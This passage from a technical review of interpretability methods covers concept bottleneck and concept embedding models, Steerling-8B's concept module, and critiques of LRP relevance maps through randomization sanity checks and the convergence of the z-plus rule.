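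They compared CEMs with jointly trained CBMs on CUB and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | CUB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 73.4% | 26.8% |
| CBM, concepts rounded to 0 or 1 | 67.1% | 24.2% |
| CBM, concept probabilities | 73.0% | 25.1% |
| CEM | 77.1% | 30.6% |

The CelebA task was to identify one of 256 combinations of eight facial attributes, only six of which served as concepts. Even with perfect scores for those six, four combinations would remain possible. A CEM's vectors can carry information about the other two attributes.

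The CEM beat the ordinary network on both tasks, but that network was fairly weak on birds. Using a different underlying architecture, Koh and colleagues' ordinary network got 82.5% right on CUB, and their joint CBM got 80.1%. Vectors improved accuracy under the same conditions, but the comparison doesn't show that a CEM outperforms the best ordinary networks.

An artificial task shows where the additional accuracy can come from. The correct answer is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of two concept scores can compute this, and the CBMs, which had linear label predictors, were right only 51% of the time. The CEM also had a linear label predictor but was right 99% of the time. If its presence and absence vectors had been the same for every input, its output would have been a weighted sum of the two concept probabilities, and it would have failed too. The vectors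 must therefore have varied with the input in ways the probabilities did not show.

A CEM's concept probabilities explain its answer less completely than a CBM's scores do, because two birds with identical probabilities can have different vectors and receive different answers. The vectors' additional information is a form of leakage, which Parisini and colleagues consider a reason to doubt that CEMs are interpretable. However, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *Position* that some of this leakage is necessary when the concepts are incomplete.

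Intervening to correct concepts improved the CEM far more than the CBMs on CelebA, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that CBMs often benefited more on CUB, where the concepts describe the species almost completely. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) also reports a smaller gain for the CEM on CUB. CEMs lose less accuracy when someone enters a few wrong concept values, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues count as an advantage because experts make mistakes. But a model that partly ignores its concept probabilities would tolerate wrong values too, so this tolerance can also be a sign that the stated concepts matter less.

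### What the scores leave unexplained

Even in an ordinary CBM, only the last step is readable. The concept predictor that Koh and colleagues used for birds was Inception-v3, an opaque deep image network of the kind LRP was designed to explain. A score of 0.2 for "hooked beak" could mean that the beak looks straight, that a branch hides its tip, or that the network is responding to something else in the photograph. Because a concept score is a network output, LRP could divide it among the pixels, but the resulting map would need testing, as any LRP map does.

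In one experiment, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training images, each species had its own type of scene, such as a forest path. For the test, they reassigned the scenes, so a cuckoo from the forest path might appear in a coffee shop. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of the test images, and the joint CBM in 48.2%. Koh and colleagues attribute the CBM's advantage to concepts that several species share, because these appeared against several types of background in training.

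However, the CBM's concept errors also rose, from 3.1% on the original photographs to 6.9% on the altered ones. The two models had different training images, so the background may not account for the whole increase. But a user who noticed a wrong beak score could correct it without learning whether the coffee shop background had caused the error.

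## Concept layers without hand-labelled concepts

Adding a concept layer near the output of a network that already performs well takes less work than labelling the concepts in every training image.

### Concept directions in a frozen network

Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed the post-hoc CBM in 2023. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe it as a light addition to a frozen network, meaning one whose weights no longer change. Building one takes four steps:

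1. Record the network's activations in a late layer for a set of images.
2. Find a direction in those activations for each concept. One way is to train a linear classifier, as TCAV does, on a separate collection of images with concept labels, such as Broden.
3. Score a new image on each concept by multiplying its activations by the concept's direction and adding up the products.
4. Train a simple label predictor, usually linear, on the scores.

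Suppose the late layer has two neurons, with activations of 3 and 1 for a photograph of a bird, and the direction for "hooked beak" is (0.6, 0.8). The beak score is then 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Nobody has to label the beaks in the bird photographs, because the direction comes from other images.

If the frozen network is CLIP, the second step needs no concept images either. CLIP is an image-text model trained to turn a picture and its caption into similar lists of numbers. The list for the phrase "hooked beak" can therefore serve as the direction.

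### Concepts from a language model

Someone must still choose the concepts. The label-free CBM, which Oikarinen and colleagues also introduced in 2023, hands this job to a language model. "Label-free" refers to the concepts, since training still requires the correct class of each image. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, describe how such models work:

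1. Ask a language model which features would help to identify each class, and filter out poor answers.
2. Use CLIP to compare every training image with every concept phrase. The score is the cosine similarity of their two lists of numbers, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. Train a concept layer to reproduce these scores from the activations of an image network.
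4. Train a linear label predictor on the concept layer, with a penalty that keeps most of its weights at zero so that each explanation stays short.

CLIP is needed only during training, whereas a post-hoc CBM that takes its directions from CLIP must run CLIP on every new image.

A later design, the vision-language-guided CBM (VLG-CBM), replaces similarity scores with yes-or-no labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes. The boxes help discard doubtful detections. Training can also include crops of the boxed regions, which encourages the concept layer to ignore the background.

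### The residual connection

Named concepts rarely capture everything that the original network used, so a concept layer can lower accuracy. A residual connection restores it by adding a second prediction, computed directly from the activations, to the one from the concepts:

prediction = F(concept scores) + r(activations)

In the earlier example of two bird species, the concepts gave A a total of 2.4 and B a total of 1.85. If the residual adds 1 to B, the answer becomes B, even though A still has the higher total from the concepts. An expert who corrects the beak score will change both totals by the same amounts as before, but no concept in the list explains the extra 1.

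The order of training also matters. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recognises apples by roundness and size while its residual has access to texture. If texture is easier to learn and both parts train together, the residual quickly fits the answers and the concept part stops improving. Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoid this by fitting the residual after the concept-based predictor. The residual then learns only what the concepts missed, and switching it off leaves the predictor that was trained on concepts alone.

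### Comparing automatic labels with expert ones

Debole and colleagues tested the automatic labels on three data sets that already had reliable concept labels. For Shapes3d, which contains computer-generated scenes of coloured objects, the task was to detect a red pill shape. For CelebA it was to predict a celebrity's gender from 39 other attributes, and for CUB it was to name the bird species.

The quality of the labels varied widely. On CUB, 97% of the concepts Grounding DINO reported were correct (its precision), and it found 90% of the concepts that were present (its recall). On Shapes3d its precision was 18%, and the best precision was CLIP's, at 32%. Debole and colleagues doubt that these models fail to understand colours and shapes, and suspect that the artificial images are too unlike the models' training data.

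They then trained CBMs on the labels. All the models used the data sets' own concept lists, so any difference came from the labels and the designs, not the choice of concepts. The task score below is F1, which combines precision and recall. The concept score measures how well a model ranks images with a concept above images without it. Both have a maximum of 1.

| Model and source of labels | Shapes3d: task | Shapes3d: concepts | CelebA: task | CelebA: concepts | CUB: task | CUB: concepts |
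|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM, reference labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Label-free CBM, CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM, Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The label-free CBM did about as well as the ordinary CBM on every task, but its concepts were far worse. Random scores would normally get 0.5 on this kind of concept measure, so values such as 0.25 are hard to take literally, and comparing the models is safer than relying on the exact values. Grounding DINO's good labels on CUB led to good concepts, which suggests that automatic labelling can work when the images resemble those the labelling model has seen.

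Barbiero and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the study by Debole and colleagues, tried a much simpler test. They coloured copies of one handwritten digit in increasingly strong shades of red and checked whether three image-text models ranked them correctly. The models often disagreed with one another and with the true order. Two of them, Moondream2 and Qwen2, sometimes changed their answer when the same two images swapped places.

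Moondream2's errors probably came from how it turned visual information into an answer. The researchers compared the model's internal activations for each test image with those for reference images sorted by redness, and assigned the test image the rank of its nearest match. This recovered the order perfectly without further training. But it needed reference images whose order was already known, which are easy to make for redness and much harder for something like joint-space narrowing.

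### Why meaningless concepts can predict well

Debole and colleagues found that label-free models scored lower on CUB than in the original publications, which used many more concepts, sometimes up to ten thousand. They suggest that a longer list of concepts passes more information to the label predictor, whatever the concepts are called.

The two-neuron example shows how this can happen. If two arbitrary directions, (1, 2) and (3, 1), replace the concept directions, the photograph's activations of 3 and 1 give scores of 5 and 10. If the original network's logit is twice the first activation minus the second, it is also 5 for this photograph. Subtracting the first score from the second gives the logit for every image, so a linear label predictor can use two meaningless scores to match the original network exactly.

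Schmalwasser and colleagues prove a general version. If a layer's activations vary along only m independent directions, and the original output layer is linear, then m random directions are enough to reconstruct the activations and reproduce the original prediction. This m can be much smaller than the number of neurons. Real activations may not fit this assumption exactly, so the researchers also tested random directions on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy rose with the number of directions, and published post-hoc and label-free methods were only slightly more accurate than the same number of random directions.

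### Testing the concept layer alone

Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore define faithfulness for the concept projection, the step from activations to concept scores, without reference to the final prediction. A projection π with parameters θ is faithful if θ minimises

E[ L(π_θ(f(x)), c) ]

where f(x) stands for the activations for image x, c for its true concepts, L for a penalty on the difference, and E for the average over images from the actual task. Jacovi and Goldberg's faithfulness compares an explanation with the model's computation, whereas this definition compares the concept scores with what is in the image.

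To apply the definition, the researchers used Elements, a set of artificial images whose objects have a known shape, colour and texture. They trained a network on images with several objects and then froze it. The task was to classify images with a single object into 36 classes. They learned the concept directions either from different kinds of correctly labelled images or from task images with automatic labels.

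For each model, they measured the accuracy of the concept scores on task images and the final accuracy with two label predictors. The first predictor was trained on the model's own scores, as usual. The second applied the correct rule from true concepts to classes, so it could succeed only if the scores matched the concepts they were named after.

| Images and labels used for the concepts | Concept accuracy | Trained label predictor | Correct rule |
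|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, correct labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Abstract patterns, correct labels | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Task images, 25% random label noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Every model classified the objects almost perfectly with a trained label predictor. The abstract patterns show that a model can do this even when its concept predictions are inaccurate. The projection was 98% accurate on the patterns but only 77% accurate on task images, and applying the correct rule to its task-image predictions identified just 21% of the objects. "Striped" meant the same thing in both sets, but stripes in a pattern produced different activations from stripes on a small object.

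The correct rule fails because the scores are wrong about the image. This failure does not depend on leakage, since the rule uses each score only for the concept in its name and cannot exploit any other information in the score.

Grounding DINO got 85% of concepts right but only 4% of objects, barely above chance, probably because most concepts are absent from any one image. If the 36 classes are combinations of a shape, a colour and a texture, there must be at least ten concepts, and each image has only three of them. A model that always answered "absent" would be right at least 70% of the time. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that Grounding DINO rarely detected some concepts, which they attribute to the gap between natural photographs and shapes on a white background. Its far better labels on CUB support that explanation, so the 4% should not be taken as typical of photographs.

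### Warning signs before deployment

A user who lacks concept labels for the task cannot repeat these tests. Schmalwasser and colleagues offer a substitute for the case where the concepts come from other images. They adapt a standard bound:

error on the task ≤ error on the concept images + ½ · d + Ω + λ

Here d measures how much the network's activations differ between the two sets of images, Ω accounts for the limited number of images, and λ is the error that even the best shared projection would make. The estimate of d comes from a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart from their activations. It equals 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error rate. If the classifier does no better than chance, ε is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.

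On Elements, d had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual increase in error when a projection moved from one set of images to another. The bound is loose, however. A classifier with a 10% error rate gives d = 1.6, which adds 0.8 to the possible error for concepts scored from 0 to 1. The measure is better suited to choosing between several sets of concept images than to guaranteeing that one is good enough.

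Automatic labels on task images avoid this shift but introduce labelling errors. These do no harm if they are random, as the row with 25% label noise shows, because they cancel out over many images. They do harm when they depend on what the network sees. If a labelling model reports a boat whenever it detects water, the concept layer learns to score water as "boat". For common types of concept layer, the researchers show that the projection stays faithful if

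E[ (c̃(x) − c(x)) · f(x) ] = 0

for every concept and neuron, where c̃(x) is the automatic label and c(x) the true one. In words, the errors must be unrelated to the activations.

They estimated this relation by the average correlation between errors and activations, which was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Grounding DINO did best by this measure, yet the correct rule performed far worse with its concepts than with those of the other two models. The measure can detect systematic errors, but such small differences are a poor basis for choosing a labelling model. It also requires true labels for at least some images.

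### Concept layers in language models

A language model is a harder case than an image classifier because it must choose the next token from thousands of candidates, and the right choice depends on grammar and spelling as well as topic. Sun and colleagues (2025) built concept bottleneck language models with small sets of concepts, such as "sport" and "business" for classifying news.

Barbiero and colleagues tested whether concepts alone are enough to generate fluent text. They trained small models on simple children's stories, using 623 automatically extracted concepts. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. A model with only a concept layer had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model of similar size. Adding a residual closed most of the gap.

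The largest model of this kind is Steerling-8B, with about 8 billion parameters. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present it as an alternative to post-hoc explanation, which they consider unreliable. They are the team at Guide Labs, which built the model, so they have a commercial interest in showing that interpretable models can compete with ordinary ones.

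Steerling-8B's concepts come from an automatic pipeline called Atlas. A language model attached about 500 million descriptive tags to short passages from 6.6 million documents, and clustering and filtering reduced the tags to just over 33,000 concepts. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages of training text. In a blind test, people rated from 1 to 5 how well different names fitted the words typical of a concept. Atlas names averaged 3.98, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. This supports the Atlas names, but the test did not examine whether Steerling-8B activates each concept in the right places.

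### How Steerling-8B uses its concepts

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens and can fill in several at once. Its concept module sits between the transformer and the output layer and divides the transformer's final activations, h, into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The named part, k, is a weighted sum of the named concepts' vectors, where each weight is between 0 and 1 and represents how strongly that concept is present. The unnamed part, u, is the same kind of weighted sum over about 101,000 other concepts that the model learned without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, each token's logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts, and the first two contributions can be broken down by concept.

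The training labels record only whether a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the module combines the concept's weights kₜ for the individual tokens into the probability that it occurs at least once, 1 − Πₜ(1 − kₜ), and compares this with the label. For example, weights of 0.5 and 0.2 on two tokens give 0.6. Other training objectives train u to reproduce what the named concepts leave out and penalize it for repeating what they contain. To limit leakage, the module also uses the correct concept labels in place of its own predictions for part of the training, as in an independently trained CBM.

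The residual is defined as the remainder, so the three parts add up to h no matter how little the named concepts contribute. The decomposition explains a prediction only to the extent that the named part is large. Madsen and colleagues considered removing the residual but kept it because the model performed much worse without it.

They report a "concept contribution" of 87.6%, calculated from the sizes of the three contributions to a logit:

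(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

This figure includes both named and unnamed concepts, so it is only an upper limit on the share that passes through named ones. For example, if named concepts contribute 2 to a token, unnamed concepts 6 and the residual 1, the token scores 89%, although named concepts supply only 22%.

### Performance and control

Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B on about 1.35 trillion tokens. They report that its average benchmark score is within roughly 10% of the scores of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models also differ in data and training methods, so the comparison does not isolate the concept module's effect on the score.

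A more controlled experiment compared smaller models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computation. The researchers conclude that the module imposes a small penalty that does not grow with scale. But it affected the smallest models disproportionately, since it made up about 89% of the parameters at a size of 10 million and only 4% in Steerling-8B. For ordinary next-token models, the fitted curves imply that the module lowers the lowest achievable loss from 1.86 to 1.19. It is hard to see why forcing a model to use concepts would help so much, and the curves are probably unreliable far beyond the sizes tested.

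If the concepts affect what the model writes, strengthening one should change the text. Madsen and colleagues tested this with 72 random concepts, adding each concept's vector to the hidden layers of a version of the model from late in the main training run. A language model rated how clearly the concept appeared and how well the text read, each from 0 to 2.

| Method | Presence of the concept | Quality of the text |
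|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Strengthening the concept inside the model | 1.07 | 0.97 |

Strengthening a concept made it slightly more evident than a prompt did, but considerably reduced quality. About a third of the concepts, among the less frequent ones, never became active however much the researchers strengthened them. The researchers attribute both problems to training without any such intervention, and they added a steering phase to a later training run.

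To find out how many named concepts Steerling-8B relies on, Barbiero and colleagues, none of whom co-wrote the Guide Labs paper, measured how its concept-based activations respond to small changes. About 500 of the 33,000 named concepts accounted for nearly all of the response. They left out the unnamed concepts, so the result doesn't show how much of the prediction the named ones determine. Even 500 concepts are too many for a person to check. Keeping only the 16 most active made the explanation short enough to read but worsened the predictions.

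Their small story-writing models show more directly how a residual weakens the concepts' influence on the output. With an unconstrained residual, changing a concept score affected the next token only about a third as much as it did without a residual. Their own design, which prevents the residual from interfering with how the concept part learns, roughly doubled that effect and had the lowest perplexity of the concept-based models. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design. But when they switched the residual off, perplexity rose to about the level of the model with concepts alone, so most of the fluency still comes from the residual, which has no named concepts.

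## Whether a relevance map depends on the whole network

A relevance map can outline the right object without reflecting what the network learned, just as a concept layer can support accurate predictions even if its concepts are meaningless. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues compared common explanations of an image classifier with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and needs neither a network nor training data. Some of the explanations looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output.

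### The randomization test

Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing the network's learned weights with random ones, computing the map again and comparing the two maps. A map that stays the same cannot depend on anything the network learned. In the cascading version of this randomization test, researchers randomize one layer after another, starting with the layer nearest the output, until the whole network is random.

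They also trained networks on shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise more than 95% of its training labels but does no better than guessing on new images. If the explanation of a CT scan looked the same for a network trained on random diagnoses as for one trained on the real ones, we could learn nothing from it about how scans relate to diagnoses.

The plain gradient passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative slopes as it works backward through the network, failed. For gradient × input, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. In the map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the outline was still visible after they had randomized many layers. The sizes of the scores also stayed correlated with the originals. But the signs changed, and the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the researchers randomized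 the top layers.

To see how this happens in the four-pixel classifier, suppose random weights change its slopes from 2, 2, −2 and −2 to −1.5, 1, 2 and −1.5.

| Pixel | Brightness | Original gradient × input | After randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.9 | +1.8 | −1.35 |
| Bottom left | 0.8 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| Top right | 0.1 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Bottom right | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.2 with the signs and 1 without them, because the pixels then have the same order in both columns. The left-hand pixels get the largest absolute scores in both columns because they are bright, so a heatmap of absolute scores partly displays the image itself.

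LRP-0 has the same property wherever it equals gradient × input. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports a similar result for LRP on VGG-16, where a bird's structure remained visible after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers.

### Nearly the same map for a cat and a dog

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) examined methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rules, including LRP, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Guided Backpropagation and DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value for a reference input. The study used three networks and 200 validation images per data set. Two of the networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, classify ImageNet photographs, and the third, a six-layer network, classifies the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

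In one experiment, the researchers kept the weights unchanged and made two maps for each image, one for the correct class and one for a random class. They compared the maps using structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. One group of methods, which included the z-plus rule (LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0), scored very close to 1. The others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

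For one image, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" were almost the same. Sixt and colleagues scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1 and found that the L1 norm of their difference, a measure based on absolute values, was only 0.000371. These maps would not help a user understand why VGG-16 scored one animal higher than the other.

The same methods failed the randomization test because their maps stayed similar even after the researchers randomized convolutional layers as well as the top ones. Randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a z-plus map, so the researchers also compared the original map with the inverted one and kept the higher score. They confirmed that a bug in the 2018 experiment had made Guided Backpropagation look insensitive even to early layers. With the bug fixed, Guided Backpropagation maps still did not change when only the last layer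 was randomized.

### Why the class disappears

LRP's backward pass through one layer multiplies a list of relevances by a matrix. Each column contains the fractions of one neuron's relevance that go to each neuron in the layer below. Under the z-plus rule, none of these fractions is negative.

Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other. The matrix then has rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). An explanation of "cat" starts with relevances of (1, 0), and an explanation of "dog" starts with (0, 1). For comparison, the table includes a signed matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2).

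| Layers passed | Non-negative, "cat" | Non-negative, "dog" | Signed, "cat" | Signed, "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | (5, −4) | (−4, 5) |
| 5 | (0.50016, 0.49984) | (0.49984, 0.50016) | (122, −121) | (−121, 122) |

With the non-negative matrix, each new relevance is a weighted average of the two above it. The difference between the two relevances therefore shrinks to a fifth at every layer, and after five layers the starting class barely matters. The signed matrix triples the difference instead, so the starting class remains obvious.

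However, it also triples meaningless differences at each layer, so a nearly even start of (0.51, 0.49) becomes (2.93, −1.93) after five layers. This amplification lets signed rules keep information about the class but makes their maps noisy. Every pair in the table adds up to 1, so checking conservation would reveal neither problem.

Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of the shrinking case. Take a sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit, and suppose that no column of the limit is all zeros and no two columns are at right angles. The product of the matrices then approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form

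C = c · γᵀ

where c and γ are fixed lists of numbers. Multiplying C by any starting relevances v gives c times the single number γᵀv. The starting relevances therefore determine only the overall size and sign of the map, while its pattern is always c. Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, which removes the size too.

This happens because multiplying by a non-negative matrix only mixes the existing columns in non-negative amounts. If we draw the columns as arrows, every mixture lies between the original arrows, so the range of possible directions narrows at each step.

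The theorem concerns an infinite product, but real networks have a finite number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how quickly the narrowing happens. They kept the trained network and its activations, replaced the relevances at an upper layer with random vectors, five for each image, and propagated each vector downward. They then compared pairs of results by cosine similarity. If the similarity approaches 1, the rule is erasing the differences between the starting vectors.

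In the six-layer network, the median similarity under z-plus exceeded 0.999999, so the effect does not require a very deep network. Convolutional layers slow the effect because each neuron connects only to a small patch of the layer below, so relevance from distant parts of the image cannot mix immediately.

### Which rules are affected

The measurements separate the LRP rules as follows. "Converges" means that different starting relevances end in nearly the same pattern.

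| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | Does not converge |
| z-plus | Converges, as the theorem predicts |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | Converges |
| LRP-αβ, α = 5, β = 4 | Converges less strongly on VGG-16, but considerably on ResNet-50 |
| LRP-0 in fully connected layers, LRP-αβ in convolutional layers | Starts to converge in the convolutional layers |

The original Deep Taylor Decomposition uses z-plus in the hidden layers, so the theorem also applies to it. The theorem does not apply to LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1, because its matrices contain negative numbers, and the evidence for that rule is only experimental. Larger values of α and β can prevent convergence, but Sixt and colleagues found the resulting maps rather noisy. LRP-ε with a small ε is nearly LRP-0, so its maps should also retain information about the class.

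Their comparison did not include LRP-γ. Because this rule lies between LRP-0 and z-plus, its maps presumably become less noisy but also less sensitive as γ grows. The effect of a particular γ has to be measured on the network in question. Most of the LRP methods for language models described earlier use LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the linear layers, and the theorem gives no reason to expect this failure there.

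DeepLIFT was the only modified method that passed. Its rule for linear layers lets positive relevance become negative and vice versa. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too, which supports their view that negative relevance is essential.

They suggest several reasons why few people had noticed. Nobody knows the correct explanation of a network's decision, so a strange map can be blamed on the network. Most benchmark photographs also contain only one kind of object, so a map that always highlights that object looks right. The problem may not matter in some applications, such as locating signs of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan, where small local features may be enough because the scan contains no competing object.

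LRP's developers had already reported the symptom in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*. Because critics and developers agree, the finding is hard to dispute when LRP-αβ is used in every layer.

### What composite rules restore

One proposed remedy, contrastive LRP, subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen class. In the two-neuron example, subtracting the "dog" result from the "cat" result after five layers leaves (0.00032, −0.00032). Rescaling would turn this into a map with strong contrast. Sixt and colleagues accept that such methods make maps more sensitive to the class, but the underlying maps still converge.

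Composite LRP changes the backward pass itself. When it uses LRP-0 in the fully connected layers near the output and z-plus in the convolutional layers, the maps do change with the class. Sixt and Landgraf acknowledge this in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, but argue that the maps are still insensitive to the later convolutional layers.

In their argument, convergence happens separately below each location in the last convolutional layer. LRP-0 can send different amounts of relevance to these locations, but z-plus then spreads each amount in an almost fixed pattern. If the layer has 8 by 8 locations, choosing another class can brighten or darken the 64 parts of the map but can hardly change the details within them. In an image 224 pixels wide, each part would be roughly 28 pixels across.

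A composite map may therefore move correctly from the cat to the dog but still be unreliable about which details of the dog mattered. On ResNet-50, it may not even move correctly between locations. The network's last step averages each feature over the whole image, so the backward pass starts with the same gradient at every location, and Sixt and colleagues found that the composite did not prevent convergence across the image.

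Sixt and Landgraf found related behaviour in a network that answers questions about pictures. Its z-plus maps changed when they asked a different question, but did not visibly change when they kept the question and explained a wrong answer. The question enters this network just above the convolutional layers and affects how their activations contribute, whereas the choice of answer comes only at the end. If someone retrained the final layers to answer "sphere" instead of "cube", such a map might not reveal the change.

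### What a randomized network still shares with the original

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped develop LRP, defend it in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* by criticising the randomization test. They started from conflicting evidence, since LRP and Guided Backpropagation did poorly on the randomization test but beat gradient-based methods on perturbation tests.

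They found that noise passes the randomization test. If A and B are the same patch in the maps before and after randomization, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much the scores vary within each patch, σ_AB measures how far they vary together, and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. Identical maps make the factor 1, while unrelated ones reduce it to about 0.005. A program that ignored the network and printed fresh random numbers each time would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so part of their success on the test may come from this.

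Randomizing the top of a network leaves the lower layers intact, so a faithful map should also retain some similarity to the original map. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the output cannot depend on it. Binder and colleagues randomized all of VGG-16 above layer 12, and the surface of a lake and an area of grass received little relevance both before and after.

Pixels that strongly activate the lower layers also tend to remain important. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two groups with the same number of activations, one ten times as strong as the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group contributes at least as much is 3.2%. This result follows from a theorem in the paper and does not depend on the explanation method.

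Skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it and add it to the output, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer in ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones. They used LRP to separate the relevance that flowed through the random weights from the relevance that went around them. Only the relevance through the weights, which was the smaller part, changed much. Since the network's behaviour had changed little, a map that changed completely would have been less faithful.

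These results undermine any ranking of methods by how much their maps change. The cat and dog comparison still counts against z-plus, because the weights and activations stayed the same and only the explained class differed. Some overlap is reasonable there too, since grass may be irrelevant to both animals, and noise may have lowered the other methods' scores. But two nearly identical maps cannot show the evidence that separates the two classes. Binder and colleagues' VGG-16 experiment used LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and LRP-γ in the convolutional ones, with γ falling from 1 to 0.01, so it provides little evidence about z-plus.

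### How to use the test

Binder and colleagues accept that changing a network's behaviour should change its explanation. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomization has an effect, not to compare the sizes of the effects. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise treats passing the test as a necessary condition that even a simple method should meet.

Several changes to the test make a failure more informative. Comparing signed scores keeps the image's brightness from dominating the result, as the four-pixel example shows. Binder and colleagues cite earlier work in which integrated gradients failed the test with absolute scores and passed with signed ones. They also propose leaving out pixels to which the unchanged layers do not respond, and subtracting the relevance that travels through skip connections. Both steps are hard to define in general, and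 the second must be adapted to each architecture.

Two other tests leave the network unchanged, which avoids the problem of explaining an artificial network. One compares the maps for two classes. The other, used by Sixt and colleagues, propagates two random lists of relevance and compares the results. If the results are nearly the same in either test, the rule has lost information about the upper layers. A difference is weaker evidence that the rule has kept that information, since maps of random numbers would also differ between classes.

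Researchers sometimes still conclude more from the test than it supports. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies cascading randomization to a new image model, finds low similarity between the maps, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. The result shows that the maps depend on the model's weights, but a map can depend on every weight and still assign relevance to the wrong pixels.

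### Whether Deep Taylor theory supports the rules

Deep Taylor Decomposition gives a derivation of the z-plus rule, so Sixt and Landgraf asked how the rule could fail so badly. They object to the root points the rules use, which are points where a neuron's relevance is zero, and to the freedom the theory allows in choosing them.

A ReLU network is linear within small regions of its input space, where the same neurons stay active and the slopes do not change. An expansion that uses only slopes is exact if the root point lies in the same region as the input. Outside that region, the slopes may be quite different. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the region in which the root point may lie, and the usual rules do not restrict their root points to it.

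Researchers tested whether the slopes at the root points match the slopes at the input, using an untrained three-layer network with ten inputs and ten neurons per layer. They calculated the root points for LRP-0, LRP-γ, w² and z-plus on 1,000 random inputs. The slopes should have matched every time, but no rule achieved this. For one rule, only 38.7% matched, and 13.85% of the root points gave exactly the same network output as the original input, so comparing the two cannot explain that output.

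Matching slopes do not guarantee that two points are in the same region, so the true share of valid root points could be lower still. One small network can disprove a general guarantee, but it does not show how often the rules fail in trained networks. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse because they can divide their input space into far more regions.

Negative biases do not solve the problem. Montavon and colleagues required biases to be zero or negative so that an input of zero would be a root point. If the neuron h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂) had a bias of −1, it would output zero there. But it would also be inactive, with slopes of zero, so an expansion around that point would assign no relevance to either input.

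Even valid root points leave a dilemma. If they stay fixed when the layer's input changes slightly, the relevances reduce to the form of gradient × input mentioned earlier, which Sixt and Landgraf write as

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where x̃ is the root point at the input layer, ∇f(x) is the list of slopes and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. With a root point of zero that has no relevance of its own, this is gradient × input itself, whose noise Deep Taylor Decomposition was supposed to avoid.

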